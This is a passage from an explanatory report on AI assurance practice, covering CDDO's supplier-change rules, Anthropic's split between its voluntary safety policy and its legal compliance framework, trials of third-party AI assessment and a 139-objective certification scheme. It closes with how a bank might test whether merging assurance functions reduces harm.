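CDDO is stricter about supplier changes than most firms could easily be. If a supplier alters its model, CDDO sets a "presumption to pause" until the department has retested the service. An R4 service must halt until the senior responsible owner approves its return. This protects people from an untested model, but the benefits office would need enough staff to sort claims by hand in the meantime. Without them, it would have to either use the untested system or leave claimants unpaid.

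The single evidence pack should reduce duplication, because CDDO expects one piece of evidence to satisfy several of the five frameworks, one of which has 146 questions. CDDO also gives assessors a four-point scale for answers. "We have tested this" earns one point, while four points require a test result, a control, a named owner and a plan to revise the control. But CDDO reports no results from departments, so we can't tell from the plan whether the approach saves time or prevents mistakes.

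CDDO says the most common failure it sees is a department never deploying its AI because nobody knows what is good enough. If the plan fixes that, the first visible result will be more launches, which could help the public but aren't evidence that the services are safer.

### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

Anthropic deliberately separates its safety policy from its legal compliance framework. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and covers catastrophic risks, such as models that help people make biological weapons. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 leaves any legal requirements that exceed or differ from the policy to separate documents.

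The main legal document is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic introduced shortly before California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic's framework does this for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and AI sabotage or loss of control.

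The two documents only partly overlap. Both cover biological weapons and sabotage. The voluntary policy also has a threshold for AI that automates research, but its table of thresholds has no separate row for cyberattacks. The term "catastrophic risk" has its plain meaning in the voluntary policy but a specific definition in the law.

Keeping its own policy separate from its legal commitments lets Anthropic change the policy without rewriting those commitments. It has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The February version dropped a commitment to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace of development. Dropping the commitment shows how much a company can change a voluntary policy. Anthropic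 said the law would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments.

The drawback is that the two documents can become inconsistent. If the safety team revised its view of a model's ability to help attackers and the legal team didn't hear about it, Anthropic could publish conflicting accounts of the same model. Both teams need the same test results, even though they use them in different arguments. The bank could also keep two documents, a voluntary assurance case and a legal crosswalk, that both draw on one register.

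Under Anthropic's policy, internal experts draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Both bodies must approve the report in advance if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

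Under this arrangement, the responsible scaling officer approves deployments, interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and receives reports that the company has broken it. Anthropic limits the danger of giving one person this much power by letting staff take complaints to another executive, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. At least 200 employees also see each risk report unredacted.

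Outsiders provide two further checks. Roughly once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, focusing on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In a separate external review, reviewers examine the reasoning in a risk report and publish their criticisms. Anthropic must commission this second review when a report covers a model above Anthropic's threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. These reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and the trust has to approve them. Anthropic could pass the procedural review even if its reasoning about risk was wrong, so the review of that reasoning is the more useful check on safety.

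### An outside assessor's early trials

Even an independent internal auditor works for the bank. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a process for assessors from outside the organisation. The assessor interviews leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and people affected by the system, and asks for the data, code and documents. The questions range from why the organisation chose to use AI to how it monitors the live system.

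The assessor then scores each topic twice, once for how the team worked and once for what resulted, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For example, one pair covers whether the team found out how people already do the job and whether the finished system fits that job. The overall grades are borrowed from financial auditing. The lowest means the assessor didn't get enough access to judge the system, which would be a useful verdict on a secretive provider.

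Kim and colleagues tried the process on two systems. The first labelled business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four people. The second helped allocate housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven.

They found faults that a model test would have missed. Leaders had pushed for the document tool partly to show that the firm was doing something with AI, and the team hadn't properly consulted the intended users. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The users disliked the tool, and the firm never deployed it. In the housing project, three successive teams had worked on the model, and a user couldn't find out how the model's recommendations affected people. Kim and colleagues conclude that assessors should start early, while a bad idea is still easy to abandon and the people who came up with it are still there.

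The trials show that one broad review can find problems, but they tested only half of the method. Kim and colleagues didn't collect data, performance results or documentation from either system, so they couldn't judge the outcomes. They had also used interviews about the document tool to design the scoring table, which made the table more likely to pick up that tool's faults. The firm had already withdrawn the tool, so the findings came too late to help its potential users.

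Six experts mostly viewed the process favourably after a 10-minute presentation, but one couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. Others worried about the cost. The funders included a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University sponsored by the accountancy firm PwC, which sells assurance services. None of this makes the findings wrong. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say a proper test would randomly assign organisations to use the process and follow them for years.

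### A certification scheme with 139 objectives

In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a more technical attempt to combine assessments. Working with CertX, a Swiss certification company, they drew on 38 laws, standards and guidance documents to write a single list of objectives. Each objective comes with one or more ways to meet it, such as a procedure, a document or a test.

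| Aspect | Objectives | Ways to meet them |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |
| Total | 139 | 260 |

They put the list in Jira, an ordinary project-tracking program. Jira links each objective to its evidence and to the other objectives that depend on it. When developers change the model's code or data, a separate program retrains the model, repeats the tests and stores the results. A certifier can copy the list for each new customer. This is close to the shared register that the bank needs, with much of the updating automated.

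Only two of the 139 objectives fall under safety. That isn't necessarily a fault, because tests of reliability and human oversight also help to prevent harm, and one demanding objective can matter more than 20 easy ones. But Forster and colleagues began with reliability and transparency partly because those were easier to automate. A joined programme can develop the same bias if it measures what its software handles best. In the scheme, reliability means that the AI performs consistently, so a system could do well on it even if its users had no fallback.

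Forster and colleagues tested their workflow and methods on a model that classifies skin lesions and another that detects vehicles on construction sites. These cases show that the tools can run on two different kinds of images. The researchers say the cases also demonstrate the scheme's effectiveness, but they don't report how many faults it found or how many hours it saved, and they don't compare patients or site workers with and without it. They also say that language models, like the one behind the bank's assistant, will need new requirements and methods.

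One change in the scheme hints at reduced duplication. An early version had 256 ways to meet its transparency and reliability objectives, and the current version has 158. The whole list has grown only to 260, even though it now also covers oversight, safety and security. Forster and colleagues don't explain the change. They may have removed duplicates, but they may also have moved some entries to other aspects or demanded less.

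### Less paperwork or less harm?

Organisations had reasons to merge their assurance work long before AI. Forster and colleagues note that the ISO standards for quality management and information security both call for careful documentation and regular audits. The ISO standard for environmental management has a similar structure, so a manufacturer can use one procedure for controlling documents and one schedule of internal audits for all three. This reduces paperwork almost by definition. To learn whether it also reduces defects, spills or data breaches, researchers would have to count them, not only ask managers whether the merger saved time.

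The same distinction applies to the bank. Cutting the number of questions for the provider from 400 to 220 saves time that specialists could spend on testing. But if the provider answers one of the 60 shared questions wrongly, all four functions will rely on the same mistake.

The evidence that joining the functions reduces paperwork is stronger than the evidence that it prevents harm. CDDO's single pack and Shelby's single register would plausibly reduce duplicated work, though there is no measurement for either. The trials by Kim and colleagues found real organisational problems, which is closer to preventing harm, but nobody checked whether fixing such problems made a system safer. New York's bias audits illustrate that a tool can still be unfair after its audit is complete. The evidence on separate functions is no better, because the sources that criticise them don't measure harm either.

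The bank can't tell from its own incident count whether joining its functions worked. Suppose it had four serious incidents in the year before the change and two in the year after. If the true average were still four, chance alone would produce two or fewer in about 24% of years. Researchers would need to compare about 12 banks that had joined their functions with 12 otherwise similar banks that hadn't, over a full year, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the average from four to two.

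The bank could get an answer sooner by copying old go-live files and planting one fault in each, such as a test of an outdated model or a fallback with no staff. One group of reviewers would work function by function, and another would use the shared register and meet before deciding. If separate reviewers caught 60% of the faults and joint reviewers 80%, the bank would need about 80 faulty files for each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It should also include files without faults, because reviewers who rejected everything would catch every fault.

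The result could depend on which faults the bank plants. Joint reviewers will probably be better at noticing mismatched model versions, and separate specialists at finding a subtle statistical error or a missing contract clause. The bank should plant both kinds and count how many of each are found, since joining the functions may improve detection of one kind and worsen detection of the other.
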